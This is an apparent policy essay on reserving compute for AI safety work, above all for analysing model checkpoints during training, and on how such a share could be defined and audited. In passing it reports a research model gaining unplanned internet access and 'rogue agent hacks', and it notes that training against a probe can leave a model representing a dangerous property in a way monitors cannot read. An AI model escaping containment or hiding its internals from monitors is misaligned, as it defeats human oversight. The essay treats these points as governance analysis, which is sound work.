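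This is the real example closest to a reserve attached to a run. The compute for it grows automatically with the amount of training, and the safety team does not have to bid for it every quarter. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. The activation classifiers do part of what interpretability researchers want, since they read the model's internals during training. But OpenAI did not set the compute aside for interpretability. The 20 percent also covers the investigators, which probably use far more compute than the classifiers, and the system looks for dangerous activity as it happens but doesn't show what else the model has learned.

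OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The two-week pause and the September pause were each about as long as four three-day waits for interpretability results. But OpenAI was responding to containment failures and had no schedule for examining checkpoints.

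The August restrictions also provide rare data on where chips go when work on a model is restricted. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it into more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent over the next week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by around 2 percent.

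If the developer could find other work for 85 percent of a paused training run's chips, a three-day wait in the illustration would waste about $1 million of compute instead of $7 million. The saving may be smaller in pretraining, because a single job occupies a large cluster and the developer would have to find enough other jobs to fill it for a few days. The replacement work could also be less valuable. Even so, the cost of idle chips seems a weaker argument against waiting than it did at first. The new model would still be delayed, which may be what the developer minds most.

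The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* is less favourable, saying that the compute "moved rather than stopped". A pause does not by itself give safety researchers more chips. OpenAI used most of its Astra-class compute in these workloads from July 20 to August 6 to test safety and security improvements, so it can redirect a frontier model's chips to safety work when it chooses. After August 7, most of the chips Astra lost went to training and experiments on other models. A reserve attached to the run could have given the interpretability team first claim on them.

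### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Mid-run analysis also needs scheduled pauses, because a team can't prepare for one that follows an accident.

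Anthropic planned its next delay, which Amodei announced on November 30. The company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei presents the company's measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes.

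Leaving the illustrative cluster idle for six weeks would cost about $100 million, but Anthropic's chips are unlikely to be idle because the company is continuing its smaller experiments. Amodei expects these to make up some of the delay but "far from all" of it, so Anthropic is accepting a later model. A developer prepared to do that could also accept four three-day stops during the run, which would take less than a third of the six weeks. Investors did not seem to object. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

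Researchers could use the postponement to build tools and test them on older models before the run. It does not guarantee researchers chips or checkpoints once training starts, and none of the published measures reserves compute for interpretability. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation. A team with about 6,700 H100s could complete a full analysis in two weeks, but the model would already be trained.

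### Whether chips are the scarce resource

Anthropic's other measures suggest the objection that people, tools and access to the weights limit this work more than chips do. Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the earlier group came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Nolan had earlier reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that the company is replacing outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal.

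If Anthropic had mainly lacked chips for safety, it would have had less reason to move so many people. Those who came from pretraining and inference also have the skills for mid-run analysis. But Anthropic has not said how many of the reassigned staff will work on interpretability, and much of the work it describes is security. The reassignments are therefore good evidence that safety work in general needs more staff, but only indirect evidence about mid-run analysis.

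The less compute each analysis takes, the more the supply of reviewers limits how many can be done. If each checkpoint needs three weeks of one reviewer's time, or 125 hours, four checkpoints take 500 hours, which one person could manage during a three-month run. The 80 checkpoints that low-compute updates might allow would take 10,000 hours, or about 19 full-time reviewers who understood both the model and the methods. With a 6 percent share, chips limit the number of full analyses, but reviewers would be the limit if the developer used low-compute updates instead.

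OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A fixed percentage would triple the safety team's compute spending too, and it would be hard to train new interpretability researchers that fast.

A lack of tools or access can stop the work even when chips and people are available. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then moved its research into more secure environments one workload at a time. It moved safety and alignment workloads first, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August. Even a safety team with a large share of compute could have had to wait. Better protection of the weights, one of the main reasons for Anthropic's delay, could also make it harder for researchers to copy a checkpoint to their own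 cluster. A developer could avoid some of these delays by approving the team's access and testing its software before the run begins.

Chips are still scarce, however. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that turns away paying customers is unlikely to have tens of thousands of chips free whenever a checkpoint appears. A shortage of chips can therefore limit analysis in a particular week, even if people are the tighter limit over a year.

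AI agents could ease the shortage of people. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Staff said agents were especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions after attendance fell. Skill with infrastructure is useful for mid-run analysis, where much of the effort goes into getting an unfinished model to run on different chips. Agents could also run the intervention tests and shortlist features for human reviewers.

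Agents are less dependable on longer tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's success rates by task length count only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Interpretability tasks often lack a way to establish the outcome, because nobody has a correct list of a frontier model's features to compare with the agents' answers. Researchers could use copies of a checkpoint with planted flaws to test the agents as well as the detectors.

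Agents also need chips. The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. If ten interpretability researchers each used $7,000 a day throughout a 93-day run, their agents would cost $6.5 million. The 1.2 units set aside for mid-run analysis are worth about $18 million at $2 per H100-hour, so the agents would take more than a third of that budget. The share would be smaller if the inference were priced at OpenAI's own cost. A developer that relies on agents to make up for a shortage of reviewers would therefore need a larger reserve, and would need the extra chips in the same weeks as the rest of the analysis.

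## Who gives up the compute

Apart from the few chips that sit idle, every chip a developer reserves for safety would otherwise serve customers or do capability research. Taking chips from customers reduces revenue but leaves the next model on schedule, while taking them from capability research delays the next model and gives safety researchers more time before it arrives. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two sources in a mathematical model.

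### How Gan's model works

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. A single developer divides its compute three ways:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. The baseline values are x = 50 percent, s = 5 percent and i = 45 percent. Total compute, K, doubles every six months, so even a constant share provides more compute over time.

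Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. It grows tenfold by the end, because better models speed up research. The square root means that halving the research share slows progress at a given capability and date by 29 percent, not 50. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. A developer that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months later, and the delay is that short because the developer reaches the later stages with more compute.

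Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. At the baseline share, S grows by about 0.086 a month. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

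A catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model. Knowledge reduces both, and about eight months of safety research at the baseline share halves the later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator chooses the shares to make that probability as low as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. Each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake the developer.

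The probabilities in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them as illustrations. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also runs the model at 25 percent. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on the same example, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

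### Customers or capability research

In the model, moving a percentage point of compute to safety research reduces hazard 25 percent more if the point comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Both add the same amount of safety research, but slowing capability research also gives knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. Each point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days.

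Whether that delay is worth it depends on how much of the capability research compute can go to customers once the period ends and the developer no longer needs it. If all of it can, customers' share rises to 95 percent, and they lose a lot with every month of delay. If none of it can, perhaps because the developer built the hardware for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less. Gan finds that taking safety compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers when their share after completion is below 63.5 percent, and a larger loss when it is above.

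The assumed catastrophe risk doesn't affect this threshold, since it scales the benefits of both options equally. Other assumptions affect it a great deal. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, instead of 50, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use later. The same is true if customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut hurts them more.

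Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public suggests that real developers may be past that point. Gan calculates from it that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and internal use as well as research, so research's share could still be under 64 percent. But the filing states that demand has historically exceeded the company's capacity, and OpenAI has had to turn away new subscribers to its most expensive plan. Because customers are already short of compute, capability research looks like the better source for a reserve today, although the evidence is far from conclusive.

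### Early or constant spending

Suppose all the compute for the extra safety research comes from customer services, and capability research keeps its 50 percent share. The table shows what the developer can achieve within the 11.5 percent limit on lost services.

| Schedule for safety research | Safety share | Catastrophe probability, 75% case | Catastrophe probability, 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|
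| Baseline | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Up to eleven changes | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

*Modelled results from assumed inputs. The 25 percent figure for the schedule with one change follows from scaling the hazard in the 75 percent case.*

Reserving more compute early works better because knowledge gained at the start protects against nearly all of the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. In the schedule with one change, the higher share still lasts for about the first 12 of the 18 months. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

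A constant share does nearly as well as the best changing schedule only when the limit on lost services is very loose. If customers can lose up to 69 percent of their services, the chance of catastrophe is 31 percent with a constant share and 30 percent with the best changing schedule. The results are close because safety research gets almost half of all compute throughout.

A regulator who wants a constant share for simplicity can choose one without knowing exactly how productive safety research is. Gan tested 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. At the 11.5 percent limit, in the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best one chosen with full knowledge.

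The other three versions assume that each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Capabilities then arrive sooner and customers lose fewer services, so the overlap would justify a larger safety share within the same limit on lost services. A regulator who chose the share in advance, without knowing about the overlap, would set it up to 5.9 percentage points too low if customers can use all the freed compute later.

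### Inspecting one training run

Gan counts interpretability as part of a general stock of safety knowledge. This fits new methods, which researchers can use on many later models. But analysis during a training run also produces findings about a particular checkpoint, and these can go out of date within weeks.

In the baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a developer at full speed passes through in the last three months. By then, the best schedule has already cut safety research to 5 percent. That is sensible if safety research produces general knowledge, because earlier research still protects later models. But work that involves inspecting a particular model can't be done early, because it has to wait until that model's training starts.

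Under the assumptions in the earlier illustration of mid-run analysis, and if training runs grow in line with total compute, a developer could run about 40 analyses of a training run while safety research has a third of its compute, but only about six once that share falls to 5 percent. A better plan for interpretability would devote a lot of compute to methods early and guarantee a reserve for each later run.

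In one of Gan's variations, early knowledge goes out of date, losing half its protective effect by the end of the period. Raising the safety share to 14.5 percent at customers' expense then reduces cumulative hazard by 29 percent, compared with 37 percent in the baseline. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the reduction is about 12 percent. Current interpretability methods miss a lot, so a low figure is plausible for them.

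In the equations, knowledge also reduces hazard automatically, whereas inspection results reduce it only if the developer acts on them. Inspections would be worth about eight months of safety research at the baseline share if they led a developer to stop half of all dangerous runs, but very little if they found the same problems and the developer changed nothing.

Mid-run analysis gives another reason to take at least some of the compute from capability research. Chips taken from customers let the team analyse more checkpoints, but training continues at the same speed. Taking chips from capability research slows the run, which also gives people more time to review the results. This helps when reviewers are scarcer than chips.

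### The cost of reserving compute alone

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, as the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed and the existential risk rises. With enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

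Some safety work does pay for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition generally leads companies that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But a company that supplies the model, as frontier developers do, may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The paper also deals with harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers can notice more easily than a problem inside an unfinished model.

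*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model to three competing developers. Each wants to win commercial leadership, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Gan set a one-month head start to raise a developer's odds against each rival by about 8 percent, so that competing developers would choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research.

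These numbers allow a rough estimate of what a developer would lose if it alone set up a reserve. The table assumes that the developer takes the compute from capability research for the whole period and its two rivals stay at 50 percent.

| Compute moved from capability research to safety | Delay | Chance of winning commercial leadership |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.1 months | 33.1% |
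| 5 points | 0.6 months | 32.3% |
| 10 points | 1.3 months | 31.2% |
| 20 points | 3.0 months | 28.6% |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from Gan's equations.*

Mid-run analysis would be near the top of the table. If safety gets 6 percent of research compute and a fifth of that goes to mid-run analysis, the analysis takes less than 1 percent of all compute. A developer could probably give up that much without its rivals doing the same. Making the run wait for results would set the developer back more. Four three-day waits would reduce its chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points if they delayed everything afterwards by 12 days. A general safety share of 25 percent would be a serious competitive sacrifice.

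The benefit of acting alone depends partly on how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to slow down can lead competitors to do the same. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize for leadership is compared with the rest of a developer's value. If one developer almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three almost stop.

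Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint without a regulator. In their model of two firms, a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what current safety methods can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, neither can gain by racing, and they slow down without a formal agreement. In between, either outcome can last. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which supports reserving compute for safety. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable internal models, because one can build a lead before the other notices.

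### A rule for every developer

If all developers give up the same share, none has to fall behind. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the table above, three developers that each moved 20 points would all finish three months later, and each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning.

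The rule also has to limit capability research. Gan tests a rule that requires all three developers to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety but lets them decide how to use the rest. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 58 percent when the safety share is 14.8 percent and capability research is held at 50 percent. If the rule also set capability research at the level best for the developers jointly, the probability would fall to 4 percent.

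The response is exaggerated because it leaves no compute for customers. This version of the model leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period, but real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips. Still, developers could meet a safety minimum by cutting services to customers, and then race faster. Adding a minimum for customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would prevent that.

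Under a common rule, the developers it covers don't fall behind each other by reserving compute, but customers still lose services or wait longer for better models, and developers in other countries can catch up. A developer that secretly broke the rule would gain a lead over those that followed it. Agreements between competitors can also raise antitrust problems, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

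The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry's agreement of September 2026, leaves these problems unsolved. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia committed to internal controls, external audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties, sets no limit on the speed of development and reserves no compute for safety. In Gan's model, such an agreement can reduce risk by improving safety work, but each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

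## What counts as safety compute

A developer can reach almost any safety share by relabelling work it already does. Misstating its total compute is harder, because rental contracts and electricity use leave a record of roughly how many chips it runs. But a job's purpose depends on what the researchers intend and what the company later does with the results.

The numerator is also small, so modest errors change it a lot. In Larsen and Dean's starting example, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute and non-capability research takes 4 percent. Relabelling one-sixteenth of the capability research would double the safety share. The table shows how the same developer could reach the 25 percent that the AI Futures Project proposes without reallocating any compute.

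| What the developer counts as safety | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Non-capability research only | 4% |
| Also misuse classifiers | 8% |
| Also dangerous-capability tests and monitoring of its own AI agents | 11% |
| Also training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 17% |
| Also data and interpretability research that improves training | 25% |

*Illustrative figures. The last three rows assume that these activities take 3, 6 and 8 points of the 64 that start out as capability research.*

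A company could defend every row in good faith. OpenAI widened its definition in 2024, when Altman described the 20 percent pledge as covering safety efforts across the company.

Larsen and Dean list misclassified capability work among the loopholes that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception. If safety projects get chips more easily, researchers will tend to describe their projects as safety projects. Larsen and Dean want companies to state in their disclosures that they are not mislabeling capability work this way. That would make a false label riskier, but it wouldn't settle cases where people honestly disagree about what counts as safety work.

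### The disputed cases

Training a model to follow instructions is probably the hardest case to classify, because one training job can serve both safety and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer could split the examples into safety and capability groups, but examples that teach a model to follow instructions would fit both, because they make it easier to control and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning also uses so much compute that a company could meet most of the proposed shares just by counting all of it as safety.

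Misuse classifiers have a clear safety purpose and do little to make the main model more capable. The objection to counting them is that they are part of running a product. The compute they need grows with the number of customers, so a company that counts them could raise its safety share by selling more. Larsen and Dean put them in a separate category, and Anthropic leaves them out of its 6 percent figure.

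Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. They help a developer decide whether to release a model, but a hard hacking test is also a good measure of programming skill. If the training team sees the scores and adjusts the model to raise them, the test becomes part of capability research. Larsen and Dean put evaluations under internal inference, which they divide into a capability part and a safety part, so the same test could count as either depending on who uses the results.

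Monitoring AI agents protects the company and the public while the agents work, but the compute it takes grows in proportion to the work being monitored. A developer that doubled the research its agents do would also double its monitoring, and its safety share would look unchanged. If monitoring counts as safety compute, a developer could therefore meet a minimum share without giving safety researchers any more chips.

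Interpretability that improves training is hard to classify because the same methods serve both safety and capability work. A sparse autoencoder that finds a feature for deception may also find one for careless coding mistakes, and the developer can use either to choose better training data. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. It also thinks regulators would struggle to separate the two, since the company knows much more than they do about what its experiments are for.

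### Definitions written for a cap

The two most developed definitions come from people who want to limit capability research, and both are deliberately strict. In November 2026, Westover and Sheffield published a definition of "capabilities activities" with three aims. Restricting those activities should slow AI progress substantially, and it should still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. The rules should also be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

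Westover and Sheffield point out that a rule classifying everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all three aims. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. The definition excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capability total. If those exemptions make the rules too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both. Dropping the first would put all safety research under the same limit as capability research.

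They don't expect to classify every case correctly, and they would much rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

Larsen and Dean's rule for the AI Futures Project appears stricter. Compute counts as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models in support of any of these. But their tests are looser elsewhere. They allow non-capability research to have "minimal" side benefits for capability, and they count internal inference as safety compute if it has no "significant" ones.

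Larsen and Dean acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give, but say the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capability compute to make large capability gains. This is reasonable for a cap, since a few small gains would barely speed up development. But when a project needs to qualify for reserved chips, it could matter a great deal whether the definition rules out "any" capability gains or allows "minimal" ones. Almost all interpretability research reveals something about how models work, and some of that will eventually help someone build a better one.

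Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026 similarly left out work that improves both capability and safety. The company calls its measurements a prototype, according to IT之家. It had no minimum to meet, so reporting a low figure did it little harm. Under a binding minimum, it would have a reason to argue for counting each mixed project that it now excludes.

A cap on capability compute and a minimum for safety compute also need different categories. Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow product development from their capability total, but it isn't safety research. If a regulator used their definition and counted everything outside it as safety, a developer could meet its minimum by improving a shopping assistant. A minimum therefore needs a test for what counts as safety as well as a test for what counts as capability.

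### Mid-run analysis under each definition

Whether mid-run analysis counts as safety compute depends on what the developer does with the findings. In the simplest case, a team records a checkpoint's activations, looks for signs of danger and reports to the people running the training, who continue with the same data. The team might instead trace a dangerous feature to particular documents, which the developer then removes from the training data. Or the developer might add a probe's output to the training objective, so that each update pushes the model away from whatever the probe detects.

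| Use of the analysis | Larsen and Dean | Westover and Sheffield | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | Non-capability, if any benefit to capability is minimal | Probably a narrow safety activity | Safety |
| Findings change the training data | Capability, because data filtering is on their list | Probably capability, because doubtful cases go that way | Safety only if the change does not also improve capability |
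| Signal becomes a training target | Capability | Capability | Probably excluded as mixed work |

*The table applies each definition's general wording to mid-run analysis.*

The middle row is a problem because the main reason to examine a model during training is that the developer can still change the run, yet a strict rule gives full credit only to inspections that change nothing. In the earlier illustration, safety had 6 of 100 units of research compute and used 1.2 on four full analyses. If two of those analyses led the developer to remove harmful data, and a strict auditor reclassified them, the safety share would fall from 6 to 5.4 percent. A developer close to its minimum would therefore have an incentive to find no problems or to leave them unfixed.

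Under a cap, the same reclassification makes the analysis compete with capability research for chips. A training team that has just lost more than two-thirds of its chips, as in Larsen and Dean's example, is unlikely to spend what remains on analysis unless the analysis improves the model. Wrongly counting safety work as capability work may still be the lesser error, as Westover and Sheffield argue, but it mainly harms safety work closely tied to training.

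A better rule would count the compute for examining the checkpoint as safety, and the compute for filtering data and continuing the run as capability, so that the label no longer depends on what the team found. A company could abuse this rule by having its inspection team run ordinary data research, so the rule would also have to restrict what the team hands over. For instance, the team could report a danger and the documents that seem to cause it, but not which documents improve the model's test scores.

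It makes more sense not to count training against a probe toward the safety minimum, even if the developer means well. A model trained this way may lose the dangerous property, or it may come to represent the property in a way the probe can't read, leaving the developer with a clean result from a probe that no longer works. The AI Futures Project has a related concern about models' written reasoning, and it lists not training against that reasoning among the safer but more expensive ways to build AI.

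None of the definitions gives safety credit for stopping training, the most expensive response to a finding. Larsen and Dean count downtime as idle compute, so a training cluster waiting for results would add nothing to the safety share. If the developer kept training and later went back to an earlier checkpoint, the discarded training would still count as capability research. In the illustration, either choice uses up more compute over three days than the analysis does. Leaving those hours out is probably right, since a company could otherwise count every hardware failure as safety work. But a developer could then meet its minimum exactly and still have a strong financial reason to ignore what its safety team finds.

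These disputes matter less when the analysis needs little compute. By Westover and Sheffield's reasoning, it hardly matters which category includes fitting probes or recording activations, and a developer could do both in either case. The category matters for full sets of new autoencoders, which each take about 2 percent of the run's compute. If updating old autoencoders works on frontier models, the analysis will need much less compute and much of the definitional problem will go away.

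### Possible remedies

A regulator could publish a list of eligible work, such as interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and research on supervising AI systems. Companies would know in advance what qualified, and auditors would have fewer judgements to make. IFP, a US think tank, instead proposes naming the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources from that research to spreading the use of AI or making further automation safer.

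A list of approved methods wouldn't settle most of the disputed cases, because they depend on what the developer does with the results. An entry for "interpretability" would cover both a search for deceptive features and a search for better training data. More precise entries would quickly go out of date, because the field's main tools are only a few years old. IFP's approach doesn't require such an exact definition of safety, but it gives companies a lot of choice about where the resources go. Its safety option includes work on society's resilience to AI, which a company could choose without examining any of its own models.

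A separate minimum for interpretability within the safety share would stop a developer from using the whole share for monitoring and product tests. A minimum of one-fifth of the safety share would match the earlier illustration. The rule would also have to require the developer to analyze checkpoints of models still in training, because it could otherwise use the compute on old models.

A separate minimum commits compute to one approach before anyone knows how much that approach can use. Suppose the team has four reviewers, who can handle 16 checkpoints during a run. If updating autoencoders works, training one full set and updating it 15 times would take about 0.5 units, less than half of the 1.2 units in the separate minimum. The team would have to spend the rest on autoencoders that nobody had time to study, while other safety researchers went short of compute. A minimum number of checkpoints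 would avoid this waste better than a minimum amount of compute. The compute minimum would be more useful in the years before a run, when researchers are still developing the methods and large experiments are easier to justify.

Publishing the results would reduce the need to classify research as safety or capability work, because a company that used its safety compute for capability research would be helping its competitors. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, but it would tell auditors to make sure that any capability progress became public.

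Publication works well as a safeguard for general discoveries, but much of what a team learns from a checkpoint applies only to that model. If the analysis shows that certain documents make a company's model worse at programming, competitors gain little from reading this because they have neither the documents nor the checkpoint, so the company could publish everything and keep almost all of the benefit. Publication is therefore a weaker safeguard for mid-run analysis than for most research, and it also exposes more sensitive information.

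The AI Futures Project describes an alternative that doesn't require publication. Auditors would check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The required share would depend on the size of those gains. This accounts for private benefits, but it requires the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary. Gan's finding that fixing the share in advance has little downside also doesn't hold when safety work advances capability, so the estimates would matter for setting the share as well as enforcing it.

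Finally, a rule could require the analysis and leave the developer to find the compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a voluntary version. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt common limits based partly on how well its models predict text, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Compliance would not depend on how the developer labelled its chips. The choice of limit would still matter because, as Kaplan notes, this measure of prediction does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

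Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives reasons to doubt that requirements of this kind would hold. He criticises rules under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He writes that nobody currently knows how to make that argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could then continue as before, but with official approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, and companies would have less reason to run tests in which their models might misbehave.

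A duty to examine checkpoints is easier to meet than a duty to prove safety, so it avoids some of these problems. The auditor would only have to confirm that the developer had done the analysis. But a developer could then meet the duty by using two H100-hours to fit a few probes and reporting that it had found nothing.

The requirement would need a standard for quality. One option is a compulsory blind test in which developers look for flaws planted in copies of a checkpoint. A developer whose methods missed most of the flaws would fail, however much compute it had used. It would then need compute to improve those methods before its next run. A reserved share could supply that compute. The developer would do this work on older models between runs, so it would raise fewer disputes over training data and commercial secrets.

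## How an outsider could check that the share was spent

A developer that reports spending a fifth of its compute on safety, some of it on examining checkpoints, is making claims about how much compute it has, how much of that went to safety work, and whether it carried out the promised analysis. Each claim needs different evidence. A count of chips doesn't show what they were used for, and a job labelled "interpretability" could be a study of this month's checkpoint or of a two-year-old model.

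| Claim | Useful evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has this much compute | Rental bills, electricity use, chip deliveries | The developer left out some chips or contracts |
| This share went to safety work | Job records, with an auditor checking a sample | Capability work carries a safety label |
| The analysis of checkpoints took place | Fingerprints of checkpoints, dated reports, repeated tests | The team studied a different model, or did too little to find anything |

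### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan for checking the first two claims, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Lifland explains that an auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is divided as reported and that the company has no other compute.

Larsen and Dean start with a database of every job the company runs. For a research job, the company would record the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window, and the code and datasets. It would also link the job to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents the job started. An auditor could follow these links from a safety project to a capability experiment that one of its agents launched.

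For work that serves customers, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether it later trained on the results. It would also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids retaining data. The record of a monitoring job would link to the work it monitors. Larsen and Dean require the model's name for customer, internal and monitoring jobs, but not for research jobs, so an auditor might not be able to tell from the database which checkpoint an interpretability team had studied.

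The company would then convert all its chip-hours to H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios, so that it couldn't inflate its safety share by giving the safety team old hardware.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. The company would also estimate its idle compute, including downtime, spare machines kept to replace failed ones, and new racks not yet in use. Excluding idle compute changes the safety share only slightly. In Larsen and Dean's example, leaving out the idle 7 percent would raise non-capability research from 4 to 4.3 percent of the total.

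The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error rate. Frequent publication would especially help with mid-run analysis, because it would show if a developer withheld chips during a run and provided the hours later.

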